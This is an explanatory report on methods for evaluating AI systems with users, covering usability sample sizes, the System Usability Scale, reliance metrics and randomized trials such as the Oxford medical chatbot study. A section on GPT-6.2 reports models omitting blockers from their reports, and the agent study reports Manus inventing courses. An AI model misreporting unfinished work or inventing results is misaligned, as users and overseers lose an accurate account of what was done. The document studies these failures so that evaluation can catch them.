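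Participants can also work in silence and comment afterwards, often while watching a recording. *Concurrent or Retrospective Thinking Aloud in Usability*, a meta-analysis of 29 studies, compared this with talking during the task. Talking during the task made the task longer but the whole session shorter. People who commented afterwards offered more explanations and suggestions, but probably found the evaluator's presence more disturbing. Commenting afterwards seems the better choice when researchers have planted a wrong dose, because a participant who has to justify each decision aloud may check a leaflet that he would ignore at home.

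### How many users a test needs

Suppose a problem affects a proportion p of users. The chance that one user escapes it is 1 − p. If users are independent of one another, the chance that all n of them escape it is (1 − p)^n, so the chance of seeing the problem at least once is:

1 − (1 − p)^n

Nielsen and Landauer fitted this formula to 13 sets of results from user tests and heuristic evaluations. On average, p was 0.31, which gives five users an 84% chance of revealing a given problem. Nielsen (2000) used this result in *Why You Only Need to Test with 5 Users* to give the well-known advice to test no more than five people at a time and run as many small tests as the budget allows. This is sensible for common problems, because a sixth user will mostly run into the same ones as the first five, and the team learns more by fixing those and testing again.

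The value of p varies widely around the average of 0.31. In a test of an office suite it was only 0.12, and at that rate five users would find about 47% of the problems. Fifteen users of that suite revealed 145 problems, but 76 of those problems appeared only once, which suggests that many more remained.

Problems within one product also differ in how many users they affect. If half of a product's problems affect 60% of users and the other half affect 2%, the average is still 0.31, but five users would find 99% of the common problems and 10% of the rare ones, or 54% overall. MeasuringU's *Will Five Users Really Find 85% Of All Usability Problems?* therefore limits the claim to obvious problems that affect more than a third of users. Results also depend on which users happen to be chosen. In *Beyond the five-user assumption*, Faulkner (2003) tested 60 people and drew random groups from them.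 Some groups of five found 99% of the problems, while others found only 55%. Every group of 20 found at least 95%.

For rare problems, the numbers soon become impractical:

| Share of users affected | Chance that five users reveal it | Users needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 31% | 84% | 9 |
| 10% | 41% | 29 |
| 1% | 5% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 0.5% | 2,995 |
| 0.01% | 0.05% | 29,956 |

Finding no problems in a small usability test is weak evidence that a system is safe. If a fault affected 45% of users, a test with five people would still miss it about one time in 20. Testers would need about 300,000 sessions to have a 95% chance of seeing an error that occurs in one of every 100,000 conversations.

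Counting problems also ignores how severe they are. In *Why and when five test users aren't enough*, Woolrych and Cockton (2001) found that the formula fitted their own data when they only counted problems, but that the results could be badly misleading about how frequent and severe those problems were.

The formula also leaves out the observer. Nielsen and Landauer point out that a problem is found only if a user runs into it and the experimenter recognizes it. With ordinary software, an observer can usually see that a user is stuck. But a user who has been told the wrong dose may look content, so the observer needs the correct answers in advance or an expert to read the transcripts.

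Evaluators can still study some rare harms by staging the circumstances. Few users of a medication assistant take warfarin, but researchers can give every participant a warfarin box as part of the scenario. If a third of people in that situation forget to mention the drug, a small test will probably reveal the problem. The researchers need other data, such as prescription figures, to estimate how often the situation arises. They also need more participants to measure the error rate with any precision. The FDA expects groups larger than five in the final test of a medical device.

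### The System Usability Scale

After a usability test, participants often fill in the System Usability Scale (SUS), which John Brooke devised in 1986. They rate their agreement with ten statements, such as "I thought the system was easy to use", from 1 to 5. The odd-numbered statements are favourable and the even-numbered ones unfavourable, so the researcher subtracts 1 from each odd-numbered answer and subtracts each even-numbered answer from 5. The researcher then adds up the results and multiplies the total by 2.5 to get a score from 0 to 100. A participant who marks 4 for every favourable statement and 2 for every unfavourable one gets 3 points for each statement and a score of 75. The score is not a percentage of tasks completed or of users satisfied.

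The System Usability Scale is short and familiar, which makes it handy for comparing versions. Brooke called it "quick and dirty", and his original paper reported no test of reliability or validity, according to the HRI Scale Database's entry *System Usability Scale (SUS)* (2025).

The ten SUS statements cover things like complexity, consistency and how much a person had to learn. None concerns whether the system's output was correct or what happened to the user afterwards. A user who confidently accepts a dangerous dose would agree with the statement "I felt very confident using the system", which would raise the score. A high SUS score means that participants found the system pleasant and easy to use, and a release review should not count it as evidence of safety.

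### A usability test of two AI agents

*Why Johnny Can't Use Agents* (Shome, Krishnan and Das, 2026) reports both high usability scores and serious problems with AI agents, systems that carry out tasks in other software on a user's behalf. The researchers first examined how companies marketed 102 such products, then watched 31 people use two of them, Manus and OpenAI's Operator. Most participants used chatbots often, but none had used an agent. In an hour-long Zoom session, each participant thought aloud while attempting two of three tasks, with about 20 minutes for each. The three tasks were planning a three-day holiday, making slides for a ten-minute talk, and deciding how to spend $2,000 on personal or professional development. The researchers recorded screens and voices, collected SUS answers and interviewed every participant.

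Participants generally completed the tasks, which the researchers had chosen to be easy, but 14 of the 31 ran into at least one operational error, such as a website that blocked the agent as a suspected bot. Operator often froze without an error message, and some users blamed their computer or their own lack of knowledge.

Shome and colleagues sorted the difficulties into five groups. First, people did not know what the agents could do or what the agents needed from them. When Operator asked one participant to take control and sign in to Google Slides, the participant thought it wanted the slides made by hand: "I'm giving you a job, and you're throwing the job back at me". The agents also presumed trust, for instance by expecting account passwords or choosing a hotel room without asking about preferences. They did not adapt to how closely each user wanted to be involved, and several people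 wanted a pause or stop button. Their progress reports buried important steps in long logs. Finally, they were poor at recognizing their own failures. Operator kept trying websites that it could not control, and Manus invented training courses.

Average SUS scores still ranged from 70 to 91, depending on the agent and task. Shome and colleagues consider both findings genuine because people saw real value in the agents, though novelty may have raised the scores. Scores can also mislead when users miss errors. One participant noticed the courses Manus had invented, but someone who missed them would have had no reason to give Manus a lower score.

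The study proposes measures better suited to agents, including how often users have to step in, how long they take to recover from an error, how often the agent stalls or loops, and whether users can edit its plan and undo its actions. Evaluators can get most of these from recordings, without relying on what participants say they felt.

The study had no comparison group working without an agent, and all its participants were in the United States. OpenAI had already merged Operator into a newer product when the paper appeared, and current agents finish much longer tasks, so the freezing is poor evidence about today's systems. Users still have to decide which tasks to hand over, when to interrupt and how to reverse a mistake, and these decisions matter more as agents do more on their own.

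### When participants get different answers

In an ordinary usability test, every participant uses the same product. With generative AI, two participants can type the same question and get different replies, so one may struggle where the other does not. Park and colleagues examined how this affected four of their own laboratory studies, two of voice assistants in cars and two of image tools for designers.

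In one of the car studies, interviews showed that SUS ratings often reflected invented answers and delays more than the interface design. In one of the image studies, people could sketch what they wanted, and some blamed their "bad writing" when the picture came out wrong. The researchers could not always tell whether a failure came from the interface, the user or the model.

Variation also lowers the chance that a small test will reveal a problem. Suppose a medication assistant gives a wrong dose in one session out of ten, and half of the users who see it would follow it. Then p is 0.05, and a test with five users has a 23% chance of revealing the problem. If the researchers plant the wrong dose so that every user sees it, p rises to 0.5 and the chance rises to 97%. They would use an automated test to find out how often the system makes the error on its own.

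Expectations also caused trouble, because participants fell back on what they knew from other products. Some drivers used the stock commands of home voice assistants, and some designers typed prompts when they could have sketched. Park and colleagues recommend asking about earlier experience during recruitment and introducing the system by what people can do with it, without stressing that it is AI. They also suggest a warm-up that resembles the real task, followed by time to experiment freely. In a release test, participants should get no more preparation than ordinary users will, because someone who has just been carefully taught the system's limits may be warier than someone who downloads the app.

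To trace failures, Park and colleagues advise researchers to log every prompt, output and delay, and to label known faults. After each task, researchers should ask participants what they expected to happen and what they think the system understood. Researchers can supplement SUS with questions about trust and about whether the result matched the user's intention. If the system breaks down, they can let the participant try again or switch to a prepared output.

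Some of these remedies suit interface research better than release decisions. In one car study, the team reduced invented answers by adding examples to the assistant's instructions. That is reasonable if the product will have the same instructions, but otherwise the team is testing a safer system than the public will get. Prepared outputs can keep a session going, but evaluators should still count the original failure. Separating sessions with invented answers from the rest helps a team decide whether to repair the interface or the model, although both are failures of the same product for the user.

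Park and colleagues developed their 18 recommendations by reflecting on their own work, and did not test whether studies that follow them give more accurate results. Logging, at least, takes little effort, and data that wasn't logged is hard to recover afterwards.

Models also change during and between studies. In one of the image studies, the team switched between two models to keep waiting times acceptable. It could interpret the delays only because it had logged which model made each picture. Evaluators should keep the same version throughout a test if possible, and otherwise record which versions they used. When a new version arrives, they can repeat the most important tasks with a few new participants, which is far more practical than repeating a trial with several hundred.

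## Measuring whether users rely on the system when they should

A small usability test can show that somebody accepted a wrong dose, but not how often users accept wrong answers or whether they reject right ones. To find out, evaluators run a reliance test, in which they know beforehand which of the system's answers are right and record what each user does with each answer.

### Why trust ratings are a poor substitute

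Trust ratings measure users' attitude to a system rather than their behaviour, although they are quicker to collect than data on reliance. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments on how people use AI advice, and point out that trust and reliance can differ. A person may trust a system because it tends to agree with them, or distrust it and have to use it anyway. Even if trust ratings predicted reliance perfectly, evaluators could not use them to determine whether the advice was right when users took it.

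People's general propensity to trust does not seem to predict how they rely on AI either, according to earlier work cited in *Adjust for Trust* (2025). The paper proposes asking users for a trust rating after every problem and checking whether it predicts what they do with the next piece of advice. These ratings might give early warning of over-reliance, but researchers would still need to record behaviour to check whether the warning was accurate.

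### Building the test

Researchers choose cases with known right answers and have the system give wrong answers in a fixed share of them, so they don't have to wait for errors to occur naturally. The planted errors should resemble the model's real ones, so mistakes from earlier automated tests are a good source. The test also needs plenty of right answers, because otherwise a participant could do well by rejecting everything.

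In most of these experiments, the participant answers first, sees the AI's advice and then gives a final answer. Researchers call this the judge-advisor design, and 20 of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed used a version of it. The design separates people who followed the advice from people who already agreed with it. But committing to an answer first probably makes participants think harder than people who simply ask a chatbot. A careful test could therefore show a second group the advice straight away, and have a third group work without AI to measure how well people do alone.

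Many tests let participants only accept or reject an answer. Real users can also check it, for instance by reading the package leaflet or running the code, so a release test should make checking possible and record how long it takes. Checking everything is rarely sensible. Suppose the system is wrong once in 50 answers, and a two-minute check catches half of its errors. Users who checked every answer would spend 200 minutes for each error they caught. That is too long for film recommendations but may be reasonable for questions about warfarin.

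### The formulas and a worked example

Three figures summarize the results:

- Over-reliance = wrong answers that users accept ÷ all wrong answers shown
- Under-reliance = right answers that users reject ÷ all right answers shown
- Accuracy of the pair = (right answers accepted + wrong answers corrected) ÷ all cases

The "pair" is the user and the AI working together. The last formula assumes that a user who rejects a right answer ends up with a wrong one.

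Suppose users see 200 answers from an AI that is right in 160 cases:

| | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Answers shown | 160 | 40 |
| Users accept | 150 | 24 |
| Users reject | 10 | 16 |
| Final answer is right | 150 | 10 |

Users accept 24 of the AI's 40 wrong answers, so over-reliance is 60%. They reject 10 of its 160 right answers, so under-reliance is 6.25%. They reject the other 16 wrong answers but find the right one in only 10 of those cases, so the pair's accuracy is (150 + 10) ÷ 200, or 80%, the same as the AI alone. The pair is more accurate than the AI only when users correct more errors than they introduce.

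Accuracy alone would not show over-reliance or under-reliance. A user who accepted every answer would also score 80%, with over-reliance of 100% and under-reliance of zero. The agreement fraction, which is the share of answers that users accept, is 87% here, but it does not show which answers they accepted.

The answers that users gave before seeing the advice add more detail. Suppose they were right in 110 of the 160 cases where the AI was right, and in 20 of the 40 where it was wrong. Working alone, they would have scored 65%. Raees and Papangelis describe two measures for the cases where the user and the AI start out on opposite sides of the right answer:

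- Relative AI reliance looks at cases where the user is wrong at first and the AI is right, and gives the share in which the user changes to the right answer. If users do so in 42 of 50 cases, it is 84%.
- Relative self-reliance looks at cases where the user is right at first and the AI is wrong, and gives the share in which the user keeps the right answer. If users do so in 8 of 20 cases, it is 40%.

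These users are good at accepting correct advice and bad at rejecting incorrect advice. Of the 150 right answers they accepted, they already had 108, so those cases are weak evidence of either tendency.

When the answer is a number, researchers can measure how far a user moves toward the AI's suggestion. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) describes this measure as the weight of advice. A user who first estimates 10, sees the AI suggest 20 and settles on 15 has moved half the distance, so the weight is 0.5. Like the agreement fraction, the weight of advice measures how much people rely on advice but not whether they should have.

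Evaluators choose the error rate in such a test, so they should not report the accuracy of the user and AI as a pair as their accuracy in real use. They can roughly project the latter by assuming that users would behave the same way at the real error rate. If the AI were right 98% of the time, and users still rejected 6.25% of right answers and corrected a quarter of wrong ones, the pair would score about 92%, well below the AI alone. But behaviour would probably change, because people who rarely see an error may reject fewer right answers and check less. Some participants should therefore work with a version that fails about as rarely as the real one.

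The over-reliance figure of 60% is also imprecise because it is based on only 40 wrong answers. Its 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 45% to 75%, and is wider if a few participants supplied most of the answers.

### Pairs compared with people and AI alone

The best-known evidence on human-AI pairs, though now dated, is *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), which combined 370 results from 106 experiments. On average, the pairs did worse than the better of the human or the AI working alone. They fell short of that standard on decisions and did better at creating content. MIT Sloan, where two of the three researchers work, adds that combinations were more promising on tasks where people outperformed the AI.

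Vaccaro and colleagues searched for studies published between January 2020 and June 2023, so their average is weak evidence of how people work with current models. But the arithmetic behind it still applies. When the AI is much better than the user, the user has few errors to correct and many chances to override a correct answer. Models now outperform people on many more tasks, so it is harder for a person to improve on a model's individual decisions.

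The result also depends on what the pair is compared with. In the worked example, the pair does no better than the AI alone but 15 percentage points better than people alone. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2025) proposes a statistical framework for making both comparisons. If law or custom requires a person to decide, as with prescribing medicine, the comparison with people alone shows what the system adds. If a company could let the system act alone, it also needs the comparison with the AI alone to see whether its human reviewer is helping.

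### Whether people catch errors by current agents

Newer experiments increasingly concern agents, which hand over finished work instead of advice. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) asked 36 people to complete six short programming tasks with a coding agent. The agent's code was correct in two tasks. In two more, it had a defect that made the supplied checks fail, with a comment explaining the problem. In the other two, it had a silent defect, meaning that the code passed the checks but broke a less obvious requirement. For example, one billing program ignored refunds instead of subtracting them.

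Participants fixed 28 of the 71 silent defects for which the researchers had a result, an over-reliance rate of 61%. In 79% of the cases where they missed the defect, they rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5. Their ratings of how thoroughly they had checked were more informative than their confidence ratings, but only when the researchers compared each person's ratings across tasks.

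Dissanayake and colleagues also traced how far participants got with each silent defect:

| Stage reached | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Agent delivered code with a silent defect | 71 |
| Participant did more than run the required checks | 65 |
| Participant examined a risk specific to the task | 40 |
| Participant produced evidence that could reveal the defect | 35 |
| Participant recognized the defect | 30 |
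| Participant fixed it | 26 |

Participants fixed two more in other ways. The biggest drop was from those who did some extra checking to those who checked something relevant. Many people reran the supplied example or asked the agent to check its code, neither of which would necessarily reveal the missing refunds. Testing a charge followed by an equal refund would have revealed them immediately, because the balance should have been zero. Telling these participants to be more careful would probably have helped little, since nearly all of them were already trying to be.

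Beginners fixed 17% of the silent defects and advanced programmers fixed 57%, although the groups had only six and seven people. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference, so evaluators should not assume that frequent users of AI are good checkers.

The 61% rate applies only to these defects. Participants fixed 8% of the defects in one task and 75% in another. The tasks were short, the agent was wrong far more often than current agents are on such work, and participants faced no consequences for missing a defect. One participant said he would have checked more if the stakes had been higher, while another began to suspect a trap after seeing her first results. These influences have opposite effects on how much people check, and the study cannot show which was stronger.

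*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) reports a similar problem with an agent that operates a computer. People who reviewed a wordy list of its steps, with summaries in between, missed small errors that greatly affected the result.

### Testing changes to the interface

Developers often respond to over-reliance by adding a warning, a confidence score, an explanation or a compulsory check. These additions may not change behaviour as intended, so evaluators should test each one by randomly assigning participants to use the interface with or without it. They also need to measure under-reliance and the time participants take, because a change that makes people distrust all of the system's output will reduce over-reliance too.

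In the studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, explaining an answer with examples or by listing the features behind it had no clear effect on appropriate reliance, and they note that explanations have often increased over-reliance. Microsoft's *Advancing transparency*, a survey of the company's research from the GPT-4 period, also warns that the mere presence of an explanation can increase over-reliance. A fluent explanation can make a wrong answer more convincing, and an explanation can be wrong even when the answer is right, so a thorough test would plant errors in both answers and explanations.

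The evidence on displaying uncertainty is mixed. Raees and Papangelis include showing the AI's uncertainty among the changes that had no effect. But Microsoft describes an experiment in which highlighting the code that programmers would most likely need to edit made them faster and their edits better targeted. The highlights may have helped because they showed programmers where to look, which a score of 80% would not.

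General warnings seem to have little effect. Dissanayake and colleagues told all their participants that the supplied checks covered only basic functions, and most silent defects still got through. Every participant received the warning, so there is no comparison group to show whether it helped a little. Seeing the agent fail may work better, but perhaps not for long. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came straight after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. The second figure comes from just six people, so it justifies little more than running a larger test.

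Forcing people to engage has worked better. Raees and Papangelis classify both "cognitive forcing", which makes users think about a problem before or while they receive help, and offering a second opinion as having a positive influence. They give the direction of each effect, but not its size or how much time the intervention takes. The forced step must also be able to expose the error. The coding study required participants to pass the supplied checks, and one participant said he assumed the solution was correct when the checks passed.

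Suppose the developer in the worked example adds a compulsory 30-second check to each case. Users now accept 8 of the 40 wrong answers instead of 24, and correct 20 instead of 10. They also become warier and reject 15 right answers instead of 10. Over-reliance falls from 60% to 20%, but the pair's accuracy rises only from 80% to 82.5%. Over 200 cases, the checks take 100 minutes and produce five more right answers, or one for every 20 minutes of checking. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how serious a wrong answer is.

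*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* reports that a redesigned display reduced the time people spent finding an agent's errors. Evaluators should report time and accuracy together, since people who finish sooner may have found fewer errors. In the coding study, participants averaged 10.8 minutes on tasks where they caught the silent defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it, though part of the difference was presumably time spent repairing the defect.

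### Whether users notice unfinished work

A user of an AI agent may have to judge whether it did the work at all. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol in November 2026. *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reports that they scored about the same as the earlier GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, but in two tests they more often failed to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026) lists the same finding among the highlights of OpenAI's safety documentation, and OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has a section headed "Blocker Deception". OpenAI added instructions to Codex, its coding agent, that substantially reduce the omissions.

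These tests measure what the model reports. They leave open how often a user would notice the gap, which evaluators can test with the same method of planted errors. Suppose an agent has to reorder five prescriptions, and the pharmacy's website refuses one because a doctor must approve it. Researchers could give randomly chosen participants one of four endings:

- The agent orders all five and reports this correctly.
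- It orders four and begins its report with the one that failed.
- It orders four and mentions the failure in the middle of a long log.
- It orders four and reports that the order is complete.

Researchers then ask participants what they would do next before asking whether anything is missing, because the second question hints that something is. The equivalent of over-reliance is the share of unfinished jobs that users accept as finished, and the equivalent of under-reliance is the share of finished jobs that they redo or reject. Researchers should also record when users notice a gap, since a user who finds it the same afternoon has time to fix it before the tablets run out.

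The results can be combined with those of the automated tests. Suppose an agent meets an obstacle in 10% of jobs and leaves it out of the report in 20% of those. Users miss the problem 90% of the time when the report omits it, and 15% of the time when the report mentions it. The share of all jobs with an unnoticed failure is:

0.10 × (0.20 × 0.90 + 0.80 × 0.15) = 0.03

That is three jobs in every hundred. The figures are invented, but they show why evaluators need both kinds of test. Two fifths of the unnoticed failures come from reports that did mention the obstacle. Clearer reports might remove those failures, but a more candid model would not.

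Even a good test of final reports covers only part of the problem. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that people cannot reliably catch an agent's errors by reviewing its output, and that somebody has to supervise the agent while it works. The argument is strong when an action can't be undone, such as sending a payment. But supervising takes up time the agent was supposed to save, and people may not do it. When Dissanayake and colleagues interviewed 12 regular users of AI, one said he scrolled through YouTube while his coding agent worked. A realistic test would therefore let participants do something else while the agent works, and measure whether they come back when it needs a decision.

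Complaints from early users are a poor replacement for reliance tests because they cover only the failures that somebody noticed. *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, but not everyone is sold* (Keverenge, 2026) reports that some people with early access to GPT-6.2 said it abandoned assignments too soon and wrote summaries that were hard to understand. An OpenAI employee replied that the company had made substantial changes in the last three to four days before launch, which he believed some reviewers had missed. A reliance test finished a week before launch would also have missed those changes, which is another reason to repeat the most important tasks when a new version arrives.

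## Running a randomized trial with users

A reliance test shows what people do with a system's right and wrong answers, but not whether they would have done better with other help, such as a search engine or a relative with medical experience. To find out, researchers run a randomized trial. They randomly choose who gets the system, give everyone the same task and compare the results. On average, the groups should then differ only in whether they had the system, so researchers can attribute a difference in results to it. A trial that supports this conclusion has internal validity. External validity, which is harder to achieve, means that the result also holds for other people, settings and versions of the system.

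*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial at Oxford that followed all the usual steps and had several common problems.

### The question and the participants

A trial needs a question that specifies the people, the task, the system and the alternative. Bean and colleagues asked whether UK adults with symptoms at home would recognize a possible cause and choose the right level of care more often with a chatbot than with their usual sources. A broader question, such as whether chatbots are good at medicine, would not have settled whom to recruit or what to compare.

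Three doctors wrote ten scenarios and revised them until they agreed on the best course of action for each, using a five-point scale from self-care to calling an ambulance. In one, a 20-year-old student gets a sudden, severe headache at the cinema. Four other doctors then listed the conditions that could plausibly explain each case, and their combined lists became the answer key. Written scenarios give every group the same cases and keep bad advice from hurting anyone. But participants read an organized description of symptoms without feeling the pain or the fear. Bean and colleagues recommend moving to more realistic settings only once a system succeeds with scenarios.

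The researchers recruited 1,298 adults between August and October 2024 through Prolific, an online platform for paid research participants. They paid each person £2.25 and balanced each group to resemble the UK population. Online study participants are probably more comfortable with computers than patients in general, but they have less reason to keep asking questions than someone who is actually ill.

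Researchers can also give each participant more than one system. *Towards Better Health Conversations* (2025) describes usability sessions in which people with their own health questions tried two AI assistants in random order. This design needs fewer people because it compares each participant with themselves. It suits a comparison of two interfaces better than a test of medical advice, since what someone learns from the first assistant carries over to the second.

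### The control condition and the model version

Bean and colleagues told the control group to use whatever they would normally use at home. Most searched the internet or relied on what they already knew. This comparison suits a release decision because people without a medical chatbot can usually get information some other way. If the researchers had stopped the control group from looking anything up, the chatbots might have seemed helpful.

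The sources a control group would usually use are getting harder to separate from AI. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) had to tell their control group to use Google's "Web" tab, which leaves out the AI-written summaries. This makes the comparison cleaner, but fewer people now search this way.

Differences in interface can also confound the comparison. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (Kelly et al., 2026) recommends giving both groups the same interface apart from the AI, so that researchers do not credit the model with the benefits of a better layout. The Oxford control group had no common interface, so the trial measured the combined effect of the chatbot and its chat window. That is reasonable for a release decision, since users will get both.

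Researchers also need to use the same version of the model throughout the trial. Bean and colleagues tested GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Command R+ in separate groups, so the result depends less on one developer. They chose GPT-4o for its large number of users, Llama 3 because others can build medical products on it, and Command R+ because it searches the internet before answering. Keeping the version fixed is harder in longer trials. In the laboratory trial in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), participants received new models on days 28 and 35.

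If the AI system is updated during the trial and everyone gets the new version at the same time, the comparison between groups can still be fair, but it covers a system that changed partway through. If only some participants get the new version, people in the same group no longer receive the same treatment.

### The outcome

The Oxford researchers scored each participant's final answer, not the chatbot's replies. They checked whether the answer gave the level of care the doctors had agreed on and whether it listed at least one relevant condition.

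Kelly and colleagues recommend choosing a single primary outcome, or a weighted combination, before the trial begins. This choice can change a trial's conclusion. In the Oxford study, the chatbot groups did worse than the control group at naming a condition, but there was no significant difference in choosing the level of care. The level of care is arguably the better measure of safety, because someone who goes to hospital in time will probably be treated even if they suspect the wrong condition, while someone who correctly suspects meningitis but stays home may not be.

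### The sample size

A trial that is too small will often miss a real effect. Researchers therefore choose the smallest difference they want to detect, the statistical power (the chance of detecting that difference if it exists) and the significance threshold. A threshold of 0.05 means that if the system made no difference, the trial would have a 5% chance of producing a "significant" result.

For an outcome that is either right or wrong, the number of people needed in each group is approximately:

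n = (a + b)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the expected success rates in the two groups. The value of a depends on the threshold and is 1.96 for 0.05 and 2.81 for 0.005. The value of b depends on the power and is 0.84 for 80%. Detecting a fall from 45% to 35% at the 0.05 threshold with 80% power requires (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.2475 + 0.2275) ÷ 0.01, or about 373 people per group.

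| Change to detect with 80% power | People per group at 0.05 | People per group at 0.005 |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers fall from 45% to 35% | 373 | 633 |
| Correct answers fall from 45% to 40% | 1,531 | 2,596 |
| Dangerous choices rise from 2% to 4% | 1,139 | 1,931 |

Halving the difference a trial is meant to detect roughly quadruples the number of participants it needs. Rare harms require large trials for the same reason, since even a doubling of dangerous choices may be a difference of only two percentage points. Comparing effects between subgroups takes about four times the sample needed for the main effect, according to Kelly and colleagues, so a trial that can show an average effect will often be too small to show that the effect differs between, say, older and younger users.

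Bean and colleagues chose a sample size large enough to represent the UK population. They collected 600 responses per group, but many participants supplied two, and two answers from one person tend to be alike. If the correlation between them were 0.2, 600 responses from 300 people would give about as much information as 500 from separate people. A group of that effective size would still give about a 90% chance of detecting a fall from 45% to 35% at the 0.05 significance threshold.

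Many human uplift studies are much smaller. Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, discussed 16 of them with the researchers who ran them, and the median study had 110 participants in total. A study of that size, with two equal groups and a right-or-wrong outcome, would have less than a 20% chance of detecting the same ten-point fall. The fall would have to be about 24 points for the study to have an 80% chance of detecting it.

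### Preregistration and what went wrong

Researchers preregister a trial by publishing their plan before they collect data. Without a published plan, they could try several outcomes and report only the one that came out well, perhaps without meaning to. Bean and colleagues preregistered the design, the data collection and the analysis. They had also run three small pilots, then rewritten the instructions and changed the scenarios to address the participant as "you" instead of describing somebody else.

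The trial still departed from the plan. The connection to GPT-4o and Llama 3 sometimes timed out, and the researchers replaced 98 participants who had received no reply. A release review should count such failures, as a usability test would. The researchers also replaced 13 participants because a software error had put them in more than one group. They had planned to recruit 300 people per group with two scenarios each, but switched to collecting 600 responses per group, with at most two from each person. Changing a stopping rule is suspicious when it could let researchers stop as soon as the results look good. Here the target number of responses stayed the same, so the change gave them little room to influence the result.

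Another 493 people started the study but did not finish. Of these, 392 left during the opening survey, before seeing a chatbot or a scenario. The other 101 were spread fairly evenly, with 20 from the control group and between 25 and 30 from each chatbot group. Researchers compare dropout between groups because if many frustrated users had left the chatbot groups, the results from those who stayed would have made the chatbots look better.

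### The analysis and the results

Kelly and colleagues recommend an intention-to-treat analysis, which keeps people in the group they were assigned to even if they hardly use the system. It estimates the effect of offering people the system, which is close to what happens at a release. Researchers can separately estimate the effect on those who use it, but not by simply dropping everyone else, because people who persist with a chatbot may differ from those who give up.

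In the Oxford trial, the odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times as high in the control group as in the chatbot groups combined. Odds are successes divided by failures, so this does not mean that 1.76 times as many people succeeded. Fewer than 34.5% of responses from each chatbot group named a relevant condition, which implies that somewhat under half of the control group's responses did.

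Participants chose the right level of care in about 43% of all responses, compared with the 20% expected from guessing. People in every group tended to underestimate how urgent their case was.

The lack of a significant difference on level of care does not show that the chatbots were harmless. With 600 responses per group and accuracy around 43%, the 95% confidence interval for a difference extends about six percentage points either way, and somewhat further if answers from the same person tend to be alike. A company that wants to show its system is harmless should decide beforehand how large a fall in accuracy would be acceptable, then check whether the confidence interval rules out a larger one.

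### Where the information was lost

Bean and colleagues also gave the full scenarios directly to the models, 60 times per model and scenario. The models did far better alone than with participants:

| | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone names a relevant condition | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| Model mentions one in conversation with a participant | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
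| Participant lists one in the final answer | Under 34.5% | Under 34.5% | Under 34.5% |
| Model alone chooses the right level of care | 64.7% | 48.8% | 55.5% |
| Participant chooses the right level of care | Under 44.2% | Under 44.2% | Under 44.2% |

On average, the models named a relevant condition in about 95% of cases when tested alone and 69% in conversation with participants, a drop of 26 percentage points. The rate fell by at least another 34 points between the conversation and the participant's answer. This second drop may be larger, because some participants probably listed a condition they had thought of themselves.

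To explain the first loss, the researchers read 30 conversations, one for each combination of model and scenario. In 16 of them, the participant's opening message contained only part of the necessary information. In seven of those 16, the participant mentioned more symptoms later, sometimes because the model asked. The models also made mistakes. In two conversations, the model gave a good answer and then added wrong ones as the participant supplied more details. In another two, it focused on a minor term in the message, such as "Saudi Arabia". Two people described the symptoms of a brain haemorrhage in very similar words, and the model told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

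The second loss seems to come largely from the way the models presented their suggestions. They offered an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, and only 34% of these were on the doctors' list. Participants were only slightly better than chance at choosing which to believe, with 38.7% of the conditions in their final answers being correct. One person who had to justify a choice wrote that "the AI seemed pretty confident". Another withheld a symptom and used it afterwards to check the suggestions, a clever test that most patients would not think of.

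Thirty conversations are too few to show how common each kind of failure is, but they do help a design team because the two kinds need different fixes. A system that asks more questions might draw out the symptoms that users leave out, but users would still have to pick the right condition from a list.

### Why exam questions and simulated patients did not predict the result

Developers often use medical exam questions to judge whether a model is ready. Bean and colleagues selected 236 questions from MedQA, a benchmark based on licensing exams, that covered the same conditions as their scenarios. The models usually passed. Their exam scores exceeded participants' scores for naming conditions in all 30 combinations of model and scenario, and exceeded participants' scores for level of care in 26. In several cases, a model scored above 80% on the exam questions while fewer than 20% of its users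 succeeded.

Exam scores were largely unrelated to how well participants did from one scenario to another, so evaluators could not correct for the gap by subtracting a constant. Much of the participants' difficulty was in choosing which facts to mention. An exam doesn't test this, because each question already contains the relevant facts and a short list of possible answers.

Bean and colleagues prompted a language model to play the patient, so it had to select which details to mention. They gave it the same scenario as the human participants and had it consult one of the three chatbots before answering, ten times for each combination of scenario and chatbot. These simulated patients identified a relevant condition in 60.7% of cases and the right level of care in 57.3%, both well above the human participants' results.

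The simulated patients also varied far less than real people given the same scenario. In 26 of the 30 combinations, all ten simulated patients chose the right level of care or all ten chose the wrong one. Their accuracy was also a poor guide to real people's accuracy. When the simulated patients' accuracy in choosing the level of care was ten points higher, real people's was only two to three points higher, compared with the roughly ten points expected if the simulation tracked people closely. For naming conditions, there was no relationship. These estimates are rough because each model has only ten scenarios, but even the upper ends of their margins of error are well below ten points.

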